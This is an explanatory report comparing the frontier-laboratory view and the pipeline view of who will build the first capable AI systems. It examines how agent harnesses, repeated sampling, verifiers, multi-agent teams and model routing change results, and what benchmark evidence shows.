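# Who will build the first capable AI systems: frontier laboratories or small groups that combine existing models

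## What do the two views claim?

Most AI products in use in 2026 have two parts. One is a large trained model, and the strongest of these come from a handful of companies. The other is ordinary software that selects the model's input, carries out the actions it requests and checks the results. Firms of every size, universities and hobbyists all write such software. Forecasters disagree about which part matters more for building the first highly capable AI systems. Some expect the companies that train the strongest models to get there first, while others expect small groups to do so by combining existing models.

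### Models and the software around them

A foundation model is a large model that its makers train on broad data and that other people can then use for many tasks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models chose the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) because such models are "critically central yet incomplete". In much of the dispute, one side stresses that the models are central and the other that they are incomplete. The most important foundation models here are large language models, which read text and continue it.

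Training a model and using it are paid for separately. In training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first and most compute-intensive stage as taking tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer pays for this training compute once. Each later use of the finished model, called inference, also requires computation, but a customer can buy it a few cents at a time.

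Frontier laboratories are companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They mostly rent their models out. A customer's program sends text to the laboratory's servers through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs, and gets text back. The laboratory charges by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. The model's parameters, or weights, never leave the laboratory. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines, and the maker cannot take the weights back. A downstream developer is a person or firm that builds on a model it did not train, whether through an API or by downloading the weights.

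Turning a rented model into something that acts takes surprisingly little software. In *How to Build an Agent* (2025), Thorsten Ball, whose firm sells a coding agent called Amp, writes a program of under 400 lines that edits code on a user's computer. The model is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rented through the API. Ball's own code supplies three functions, or tools: one lists the files in a folder, one reads a file, and one replaces a piece of text in a file with another. The rest is mostly a loop:

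1. The program sends the model the user's request, with a description of the three tools.
2. If the model's reply names a tool and the inputs for it, the program runs that function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.
3. If the reply contains no such request, the program shows it to the user and waits.

The server keeps nothing between calls, so the program resends the whole conversation every time. When Ball told the agent to make a small counting program stop at 15 instead of 100, it read the file, changed the number, and corrected the comment that described the old behaviour. Ball had written no rule about comments or about when to read a file, so this behaviour came from the model. But Ball needed no data centre and no agreement with Anthropic beyond an ordinary account.

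Software that runs a model as an agent in this way is a harness (many writers say "scaffold"). *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop, tools, a way to manage what enters the model's limited reading window, and controls that work whether or not the model follows instructions. Ball's toy lacks the third part because it resends everything. Other writers are less strict. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) counts as a harness a research program of about 100 lines that also lets its history grow without limit. De Macedo's definition requires no training and no particular model, so a developer can in principle replace one model with another.

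"Pipeline" is a broader term for any software that arranges model calls, tools and checks to do a task, including software in which the programmer rather than the model sets the order of the steps.

### The laboratory view

Put as an argument, the view runs:

1. What an AI system can do depends mainly on the model inside it.
2. Only a few firms can train the best models.
3. Therefore those firms will build the first capable systems.

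People who make harnesses at the laboratories often defend the first premise. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, called it "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model" in an interview that Latent Space quotes in *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026). If the makers of a leading agent work to keep their harness small, the agent's ability probably doesn't come from the harness. The second premise rests on the cost of training.

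Defenders of the argument can grant that a pipeline adds a lot. They can reply that a laboratory can write one as well as anybody, try it on a new model before customers have access, and decide who else gets that model at all. The laboratory then gets the pipeline's gain too, and gets it earlier. This version of the argument is harder to refute, and it depends mostly on the second premise.

### The pipeline view

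The rival argument is just as short:

1. Combinations of models, tools and checks can do things that none of their parts can do alone.
2. The tools for combining are cheap and public, and the models are there to rent or download.
3. Therefore many actors, and not only a few laboratories, can build highly capable systems.

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the first premise in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*. They define a compound AI system as one that handles a task with several interacting components, which may include repeated calls to a model, search over documents, or outside tools. This report also calls such a system a "pipeline". These systems were already common. The group's colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of applications built on language models looked up documents before answering, and 30% chained several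 steps.

Their main argument is that spending money on the system around a model can improve results more than spending it on training. In their hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%, but a system that draws many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. Google's AlphaCode 2 used this method, generating up to a million candidate programs for a single problem and then filtering them. The filter is a verifier, meaning any check that accepts or rejects a candidate answer. Redesigning a system is also often much quicker than waiting for a training run, so a team can try many designs before the model is replaced.

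Zaharia and colleagues gave three further reasons that have less to do with raw ability. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, while a system can look up current facts and restrict each user to the files that user may see. Developers can also filter and check a system's output, whereas training can't guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour. Finally, a model offers a fixed quality at a fixed price, but a system built around it can use more money to produce a better answer, which might suit someone willing to pay several dollars for a correct legal opinion. They concluded that leading results can come from "clever engineering, not just scaling up training".

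*AI Harness Engineering* (2026) states the premise more strongly. It treats unaided software engineering as an ability of the model, the harness and the working environment together, "not of the model alone", though it grants that the model matters.

The argument so far does not concern small groups. The 2024 essay compares systems with single models, and its examples come largely from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The case for small groups depends on the second premise, which Ball's 400 lines support better than AlphaCode 2 does. Even then, the argument shows only that many actors *can* build capable systems. To show that a small group will be first, a defender needs a further premise, because the laboratories can use cheap public tools too. The defender could argue that there are far more useful combinations than a few companies could ever try, or that the hard part is knowing the task,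 such as what a sound insurance claim looks like, and that people outside the laboratories have this knowledge. The defender also has to explain why scaffolding did not lead quickly to general AI, which, as AISafety.info notes, some people expected after the wave of agents such as Auto-GPT in 2023.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate, as Latent Space also observes. Jerry Liu, who has written that "The Model Harness is Everything", heads LlamaIndex, which makes tools for pipelines. Cherny works for a company that sells the model.

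### What "build" and "capable" can mean

Some of the disagreement is over what "build" means. Building an AI system can mean training its model, assembling the model and other parts into something that works, or operating the result. One company may do all three, or three companies may split the work.

Medprompt, one of the systems in the 2024 essay, shows how much the answer depends on who counts as the builder. It answers medical exam questions. For each new question, it searches a store of correctly solved examples for similar ones, adds reasoning that GPT-4 has written for them, has GPT-4 produce up to 11 answers, and chooses among them. OpenAI trained GPT-4, and Microsoft assembled the system. If a medical school ran it for its students, the school would be the operator. Microsoft is hardly a small group, but it was in the same position as any downstream developer because it changed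 nothing inside GPT-4.

"Capable" is just as ambiguous. It can describe a system that is the first to reach a result on one hard task. Medprompt meets that standard because it beat specialised medical models such as Med-PaLM, although those models ran with simpler prompting, so the comparison was not quite even. "Capable" can also describe a system that does most of the work people do. This is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Bengio and colleagues define as matching or surpassing people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody had built a system that met this second standard when Microsoft developed Medprompt, and a better score on medical exams was only a small step towards it.

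A downstream developer built the first system to reach a certain level on medical exams, but OpenAI built the part that supplied its medical knowledge. Defining "build" as "train" almost settles the question in favor of the laboratories. The small groups have an easier case if "capable" means "best at one task", because there are so many tasks. The two views disagree about who will *assemble* the first systems that are capable in either sense. Assembling is also the more natural meaning of "build" for a system that acts. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that an agent's actions are attributable to the model and harness together. Operating matters separately, because the operator chooses what the system works on.

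Laboratories often assemble pipelines, and small groups also train models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with web access, content processing and a chat window. Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven coding harnesses, four of which come from companies that train models: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. Small groups can train an existing model further on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues mention highly capable models that researchers tuned with as few as 1,000 such examples.

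The remaining disagreement is about which ingredient is scarce. If strong models are scarce and good pipelines are easy to write, whoever holds the models has the advantage. If several strong models are always available at similar prices, the advantage goes to whoever knows best how to use them. Latent Space compares this to an old question in finance about how much of a trader's three million dollars in earnings comes from her skill and how much from her position, in which any competent person might have earned the same.

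### What would count for each view

The most direct test is to run one model in several harnesses, then several models in one harness, and see which change moves the score more. *Beyond the Model* (2026) makes this comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. SWE-bench's default ranking for that set covers only the second part, because it runs every model in the same minimal harness. Large differences between harnesses would favour the pipeline view, while large differences between models would favour the laboratory view. The result depends heavily on which models and harnesses are chosen, however. A five-year-old model will do badly in any harness, and any model will do badly in a broken one, so a fair comparison uses only models and harnesses that were available at the same time.

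Another test is whether a small group's pipeline still helps when the next model comes out. Suppose the group takes the lead on a hard task by building a pipeline around a rented model. If the next model does as well a few months later with almost nothing around it, the group had early access to an ability that the laboratory was about to supply anyway. If the pipeline improves the new model as much as it improved the old one, the group has added something that the laboratory's new model didn't supply.

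In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka suspects that an open-weight model such as GLM-5, in a harness similar to those of the laboratories, could match GPT-5.4 in Codex or Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. He calls this speculative and adds that some training for the particular harness usually helps. If he is right, small groups need not rent models from the frontier laboratories, which would support a strong form of the pipeline view. If open-weight models stay well behind in the same harness, every small group at the frontier depends on a supplier that may also be its competitor, and that could raise its price, cut the group off, or keep its best model for itself.

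For the wider sense of "capable", the breadth of a lead matters more than its size. If a hundred small firms were each ahead on one task, that would fit the pipeline view as a claim about single tasks. But it would be little evidence of who will first automate most human work, unless many narrow systems can add up to a general one (the idea of "patchwork AGI").

Some seemingly decisive results don't favor either view. When a laboratory sets a record with its own elaborate pipeline, as Google did with AlphaCode 2, the result supports both the first premise of the pipeline view and the conclusion of the laboratory view.

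## How does a pipeline get more out of a model?

A pipeline can change what a model reads, run it more often, and discard some of its outputs, but it cannot change the model's parameters. These methods produce very large gains on some tasks and almost none on others.

### The agent loop

The most basic mechanism is the loop of model calls and tool calls that runs Ball's coding agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop in symbols. At step t, the history hₜ holds the task and everything the agent has done and seen. The model uses this history to choose an action, αₜ = π(hₜ). The environment, such as a file system or a web browser, returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ). The harness then adds the action and observation to the history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ), and truncates the history if it exceeds the model's context window.

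In a single call, the model must guess at whatever the prompt leaves out, such as the code behind a company's crashing payment page. Inside the loop, it can open the file, run the page, read the error message and try something else. Kim and colleagues build this advantage into their definition of an agentic task, which requires the best strategy that interacts with the environment to beat the best one-shot answer by a set margin. They add that a task can stop qualifying as models improve.

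The loop takes only a few lines of code, but a long run makes the model read a lot of text. In a plain version like Ball's, the model rereads the entire history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 5 million over 100, some ninety times as many.

Errors also compound over many steps. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failed step ruins the run. A ten-step run then succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a hundred-step run succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If the harness checks every step and allows one retry, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. The ten-step run then succeeds with probability 0.9975¹⁰, or about 97.5%, and the hundred-step run succeeds about 78% of the time.

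That large gain from one retry depends on the check catching every failure. If the check misses half of them, the ten-step success rate falls to 77%. The gain also requires the second try to have the same 95% chance of success as the first. Often a step fails because the model has misunderstood the task, and then it will probably misunderstand it again. If a retry fixes only half of the failed steps, the ten-step run succeeds 78% of the time even with a perfect check.

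### Context and memory

A long run eventually produces more text than the model can read at once. The harness can drop the oldest entries, replace them with a summary, or store them in a file and fetch passages for later steps. "Memory" usually means this stored text. The harness can also fetch documents from outside the run in the same way. Searching takes time as well as tokens. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of a system that must divide 100 milliseconds between the search and the model. They also point out that the parts need tuning to each other, since the model should write queries that suit its particular search engine.

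It isn't obvious that shortening the history should ever help. Tran and Kiela (2026) explain why in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context, and M any message or summary made from C. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), so a summary cannot carry more information about the answer than the text it summarises. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the full context as with the summary.

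Models overlook material in the middle of long inputs, and irrelevant text distracts them. Tran and Kiela describe this as the model working from a degraded version of C. The theorem ranks C above M, but it does not rank the degraded version above M, so a model can do better with a good summary than with the full input. Tran and Kiela use this argument to compare one agent with several, but it applies equally to a single agent that summarises its own notes. Context management helps only if the summary loses less than the model would miss in the full input.

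Kim and colleagues classified the errors in their agents' runs. One type was context omission, in which an agent fails to use something it has already established. The baseline rate was between 16% and 25%, and it fell to 8% when a coordinating agent collected and merged the other agents' findings.

### Repeated sampling

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a wrong answer one time and a right one the next. A pipeline can exploit this by asking many times and keeping the best reply.

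Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a perfect verifier recognises any right answer. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the system succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.2, ten attempts raise the probability of success to 0.89.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts could improve the results of 2024 models. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open software projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best published single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Each attempt was a complete run of an agent loop, with dozens of chances to go wrong, and the researchers changed nothing between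 attempts.

Repeated attempts could also be cheap. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug fixed 29.6% of the bugs for about 11 dollars in total. In the same harness, a single attempt per bug fixed 24.0% for 39 dollars with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26.7% for 51 dollars with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is close to the best case for the pipeline view, because a small group making several attempts with a free model beats the frontier laboratories' models at a lower price. However, a bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's grading tests, and a developer with a new bug does not usually have those tests.

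The formula also predicts better results than Brown and colleagues found. With p = 0.159, it predicts that five attempts would fix 58% of the bugs, but they fixed only 29.6%. It also predicts that 250 attempts would fix practically all of them. These predictions are too high because p is an average. If a model solves half of the problems in a set with probability 0.4 per attempt and can't solve the other half, the average is still 0.2, but ten attempts now solve only about 50% of the set.

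Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the published samples and found that Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual share, called coverage, is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Coverage keeps growing with more attempts, but slowly. Brown and colleagues found that over long stretches it often rises by a similar amount each time the number of attempts multiplies by ten, so each further gain takes ten times as many additional attempts as the last.

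A pipeline that generates many answers must then pick out the right one. For word problems with no automatic check, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer, and also tried a reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers. When they went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share that the best selection method got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting gains little from the extra attempts because a right answer that appears only 50 times in 10,000 usually loses to a more common wrong one.

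### Imperfect checks

Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. If a share p of attempts are right, then a share (1 − p)f are wrong but still pass, so the share of accepted answers that are right is p/(p + (1 − p)f). With f = 0.1, this is 0.71 for p = 0.2 but only 0.34 for p = 0.05. Making more attempts does not raise this share, because it depends only on p and f.

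Iyengar proves an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random and fails if nothing passes. Writing s = p + (1 − p)f for the chance that an attempt passes, the success rate after k attempts is (p/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᵏ). It gives these values:

| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Perfect check | Check passes 1% of wrong answers | Check passes 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
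| 0.20 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

With enough attempts, the weaker model catches up with the stronger one if the check is perfect, but it never gets close if the check passes one wrong answer in ten. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the model's own odds, p/(1 − p), divided by f, the fraction of wrong answers that the check passes. Cutting f to a tenth therefore helps as much as using a model with ten times better odds. A group that can't afford a stronger model can improve the check instead, if a better check is possible.

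Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this ceiling on real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models of different strengths write at least 200 programs for each exercise in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with a few tests each. They used those tests as the verifier, then used HumanEval+, which adds many more tests, to check which accepted programs worked. In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program turned fractions into whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

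Weaker models had more of these false positives among their accepted programs. For several of them, the share of accepted programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so they could not catch up by resampling, even with an unlimited budget. Stroebl and colleagues note that most of the effect comes from a subset of exercises with poor tests. This limits the result somewhat, but it also fits the arithmetic, since f is high where the tests are poor.

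They also asked how many attempts are worth making when mistakes carry a heavy penalty. A working program earned 1 point, a faulty program that passed the tests lost 4, and giving up earned nothing. For all four models in this experiment, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even when computation was free. If the penalty is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero. The easy exercises are solved early, so those left after five attempts are mostly hard, and a program that passes on the twentieth try is more likely to be a faulty one that the tests missed.

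The value of f depends on the model as well as the verifier. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, and 31% of the wrong programs from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch because they're nearly right. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues because they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose, for illustration, that the strong model writes a correct program 90% of the time and the weak one 10% of the time. Under the formula, 97% of the strong model's accepted programs would then be correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's. Because f changes with the model, anyone who moves a pipeline to a new model has to measure it again.

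Where no test exists, the usual verifier is another model. In a published data set that Iyengar used, eight models judged answers to mathematics problems and accepted, on average, 51% of the wrong ones. A check that weak only about doubles the odds that an accepted answer is right. Asking more judges didn't help because their mistakes overlap, and a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict let slightly more wrong answers through and barely changed the success rate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine verdicts helped by up to 4.8 percentage points.

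Tests that a model writes for itself can have the same weakness. *Verification Trap* (2026) increased the number of such tests from 5 to 30 on programming tasks that rest on a false premise. On HumanEval+, this hardly changed how often the selector picked a wrong program when a right one was available. Presumably the tests repeat the false premise, so the extra ones add no information.

### Critique and revision

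A pipeline can also have the model revise failed attempts, which repeated sampling discards. It shows the model its earlier answer with a criticism or an error message and asks for a better one. Poetiq, a small company, built its puzzle-solving systems around such a loop. If the error message is informative, for example by giving the line at which a program crashed, the next attempt starts from a better position than a fresh one would. The main drawback is time, because revisions have to run one after another while independent attempts can run side by side.

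The benefit is less clear when a model revises its own work with no outside information. If it corrects a wrong answer with probability r and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability b, one round of revision turns a success rate of p into p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r. With r = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a rate of 0.40 rises to 0.54, but a rate of 0.80 falls to 0.78. Revision stops helping once p reaches r/(r + b), which is 0.75 here. A reliable test prevents this harm because the pipeline can keep every answer that passes.

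*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compared several ways of using extra attempts on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with the same model and harness. When the agent repeatedly audited its own repair, 78% to 85% of the audits left the code unchanged. Some of those repairs were probably right already, but the audits that left them unchanged added nothing except perhaps some confidence. Across eight runs per bug, each starting with different instructions, the agent fixed 305 of the 500 bugs at least once. As with Brown and colleagues' coverage, a developer gets that figure only with a check that can identify which run to keep.

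### Splitting a task among several calls

A pipeline can also divide the work. One call plans, others handle parts of the task, and another combines the results. If each of them runs its own loop, developers call them agents. Dividing the work gives each agent a shorter history to read and lets the agents work at the same time. But they have to share their findings through messages, which leave out some of the information.

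Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents whose outputs a final step merely joins together
- agents under a coordinator that hands out the work and checks it
- agents that debate as equals
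- a mixture of coordination and debate

All of them had the same tools and prompts and the same total budget of reasoning tokens.

Compared with single agents, teams ranged from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline. On financial analysis tasks, single agents scored 0.349 on average and coordinated teams 0.631. One agent read news about a merger, another went through regulatory filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined the findings. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting objects in Minecraft, single agents scored 0.568, while the best kind of team scored 0.346 and the worst 0.170. To craft a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stones and crafts the object. Teams split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, and used their tokens to share information that any of them could have seen.

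On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a team helps depends on the structure of the task, and that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The first conclusion looks sound, but the 45% threshold is less certain. It comes from a term in their statistical model that they treat as a pattern rather than a confirmed effect, since they have only six benchmarks. Debating teams also did 6% better on a set of office tasks where single agents already scored 0.629. On the two benchmarks used to support the threshold, each combination ran on only 20 tasks, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way.

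Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run, not the share of tasks that fail, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. Teams also took more turns. Single agents averaged 7.2, independent teams took 58% more, and teams that mixed coordination with debate took 515% more. With a fixed token budget, every additional turn leaves fewer tokens for reasoning in each one.

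Teams of agents often look better than they are because they use more computation. Tran and Kiela held the number of thinking tokens equal and asked questions that require several facts in sequence. A single agent did as well as or better than five kinds of team at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too small for any real reasoning. The margins were small. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 0.390 and the debating team 0.380. But there is little reason to build a team that only ties with a single agent on the same token budget. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long input.

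Larger teams of agents cost more to run. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of agents develop applications and found that total token use kept rising as the team grew, although tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Tokens per agent is a measure of cost, so this result doesn't show that eight agents build a better application.

### Routing to different models

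Routing mostly saves money. A router sends each request to whichever model seems suitable. A cascade asks a cheap model first and turns to a more expensive one only if the first answer fails a check. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per question, the expensive one costs 20, and 70% of the cheap model's answers pass the check. The average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units, about a third of the price of always using the expensive model. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) lists cascades and routing among the responses to the high cost of repeated sampling.

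Zaharia and colleagues reported in 2024 that FrugalGPT, a framework that learns from a small set of examples where to send each question, matched the best single model at up to 90% lower cost, or beat it by up to 4% at the same cost. Both figures are best cases, and prices and models have changed a great deal since then. Savings will probably still be larger than performance gains, though. If a cheap model can answer most questions, sending them there saves a lot of money, but the system's best answers still come from its best model.

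Different models make up for each other's weaknesses less than expected, because they tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B's success rates on individual MATH problems correlate at 0.80 with those of Google's Gemma-7B, according to Iyengar. If their failures were independent, mixing the two would add 5 percentage points, but the measured gain was 1.6. Kim and colleagues found that coordinated teams of strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average on a web research benchmark than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

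Always using the strongest model can also fail. One of Iyengar's budgets allowed four attempts with Llama-3-8B but none with the much larger Llama-3-70B. Within that budget, three attempts with the smaller model and a simulated verifier solved 36% of the MATH problems. No fixed rule that Iyengar tested worked in every setting. Iyengar's method uses half of a benchmark's problems, with known answers, to estimate the inputs to the success formula, then chooses a plan for the other half. In every setting, some version of this method came within a percentage point of the best plan on average.

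### Where good checks come from

Retries, sampling, revision and cascades all need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, so pipelines gain most where checking is easy and reliable. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so f is zero. With enough attempts, a weak model can therefore match a strong one on any problem the weak model sometimes solves, though someone must first state the problem in Lean's language.

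Most programming falls in between. Tests are easy to run but harder to write well than they look. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of a test suite for agents that rebuild old software. The audit found 28 defects in the verifier, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model for all but one of them. Rejecting correct work is usually the less serious fault because the pipeline can try again, but it does harm when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data, adding a model-based check to a single run of a coding agent lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

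Even established benchmarks have such defects. Brown and colleagues ran the known correct solutions to 122 programming contest problems through the official tests, and for 35 of the problems at least one correct solution failed. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) points out that contest tests also let wrong programs through, because they cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Its remedy is an agent that searches for inputs on which candidate programs disagree. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* uses a simpler check for bug repairs. It runs the test that is supposed to show the bug both with and without the repair, and gives no credit if the test passes both times, because such a test doesn't detect the bug.

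None of these methods requires training a large model, which favours small groups. Knowledge of a particular trade can also go into a check. An insurance firm, for example, can have its pipeline test whether the figures in a claim agree. But plenty of valuable work, such as a legal opinion or a research plan, has no such test, and an expert may need hours to tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. A small group can generate a hundred answers to such a question but has no quick way to choose among them, so the quality of its work depends mostly on the model it can rent.

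## How much of the result is the pipeline and how much the model?

Researchers who change the harness but keep the same model have got very different results. In some tests, changing the harness triples a model's score, while in others two quite different harnesses score within about a point of each other. Much of the disagreement comes from which harnesses they compared and whether they measured correct answers or money.

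### Gains expressed as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to quantify the pipeline's contribution, using results that other researchers had already published. Those researchers had tested their techniques on unrelated benchmarks, and ten extra points on a mathematics exam don't mean the same thing as ten on a general-knowledge quiz. The paper therefore compares the techniques using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, adds a technique, and measures the model's score. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

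One of their examples is Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tools on those tests was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in it. This is only a lower bound, because we can't tell from the data how large a model without tools would have to be to match Toolformer.

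Most of the techniques in the survey improved results by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to a more than ninefold increase on many benchmarks. Using a trained verifier to pick the best of 100 answers was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase on a mathematics benchmark, although it made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce. The techniques' one-time costs were typically under 1% of the cost of the original training.

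These numbers support the pipeline view less than they seem to. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they aren't highly confident in any single estimate. Several of the techniques also retrain the model, which a pipeline doesn't do. The largest gain in the survey, more than 3,900, came from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Two of the three methods that most resemble a modern harness had too little data for any estimate. The gains are also narrow, since a calculator helps with arithmetic while more training compute tends to help with nearly everything.

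### A hundredfold difference in cost

Newer evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models in more than one harness and records both accuracy and cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT analysed its results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The leaderboard typically pairs a harness written for one benchmark with a general-purpose harness, in which the model does everything, including web searches, by writing and running Python code. In the strongest cases, the specialised harness matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The group estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so in those cases switching harnesses saved as much as roughly two years of progress in models.

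They also asked whether models or harnesses explain more of the differences in accuracy. Cost and benchmark alone accounted for about half of the variation (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the harness improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model instead.

That doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models in general. Strong models usually cost more to run, so accounting for cost first probably attributes part of the model's advantage to its price. Gundlach and colleagues, who suspect that harnesses will concentrate the industry rather than open it up, add caveats. Many of their results are relative to HAL's general-purpose harness, and many other harnesses would have looked far better if that baseline had allowed no tools. Most of the specialised harnesses serve a single benchmark, so they may fit its quirks and do poorly elsewhere. Claude Opus carried out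 the data analysis under the group's direction, and they call the work a first pass.

The effect of a harness can depend on the model. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file reading, an open-source research harness improved some models and made others worse. On ScienceAgentBench, by contrast, a harness that has the model debug its own code made models more accurate and cheaper to run.

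Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, with three harnesses, five models and three attempts per question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was only 6 points. Opus did worst with a plain agent loop, which used a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so the tool may explain part of Opus's gap. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, and a harness that makes a model write a plan probably helps more when the model can't think before it answers.

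### The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3

The largest differences in accuracy come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Each game has several levels on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. If a typical person finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore earns a quarter of the credit, and an agent that forgets what it has tried loses points quickly.

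The nonprofit that runs the benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features designed by the model's maker. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of how much the model reasons:

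| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

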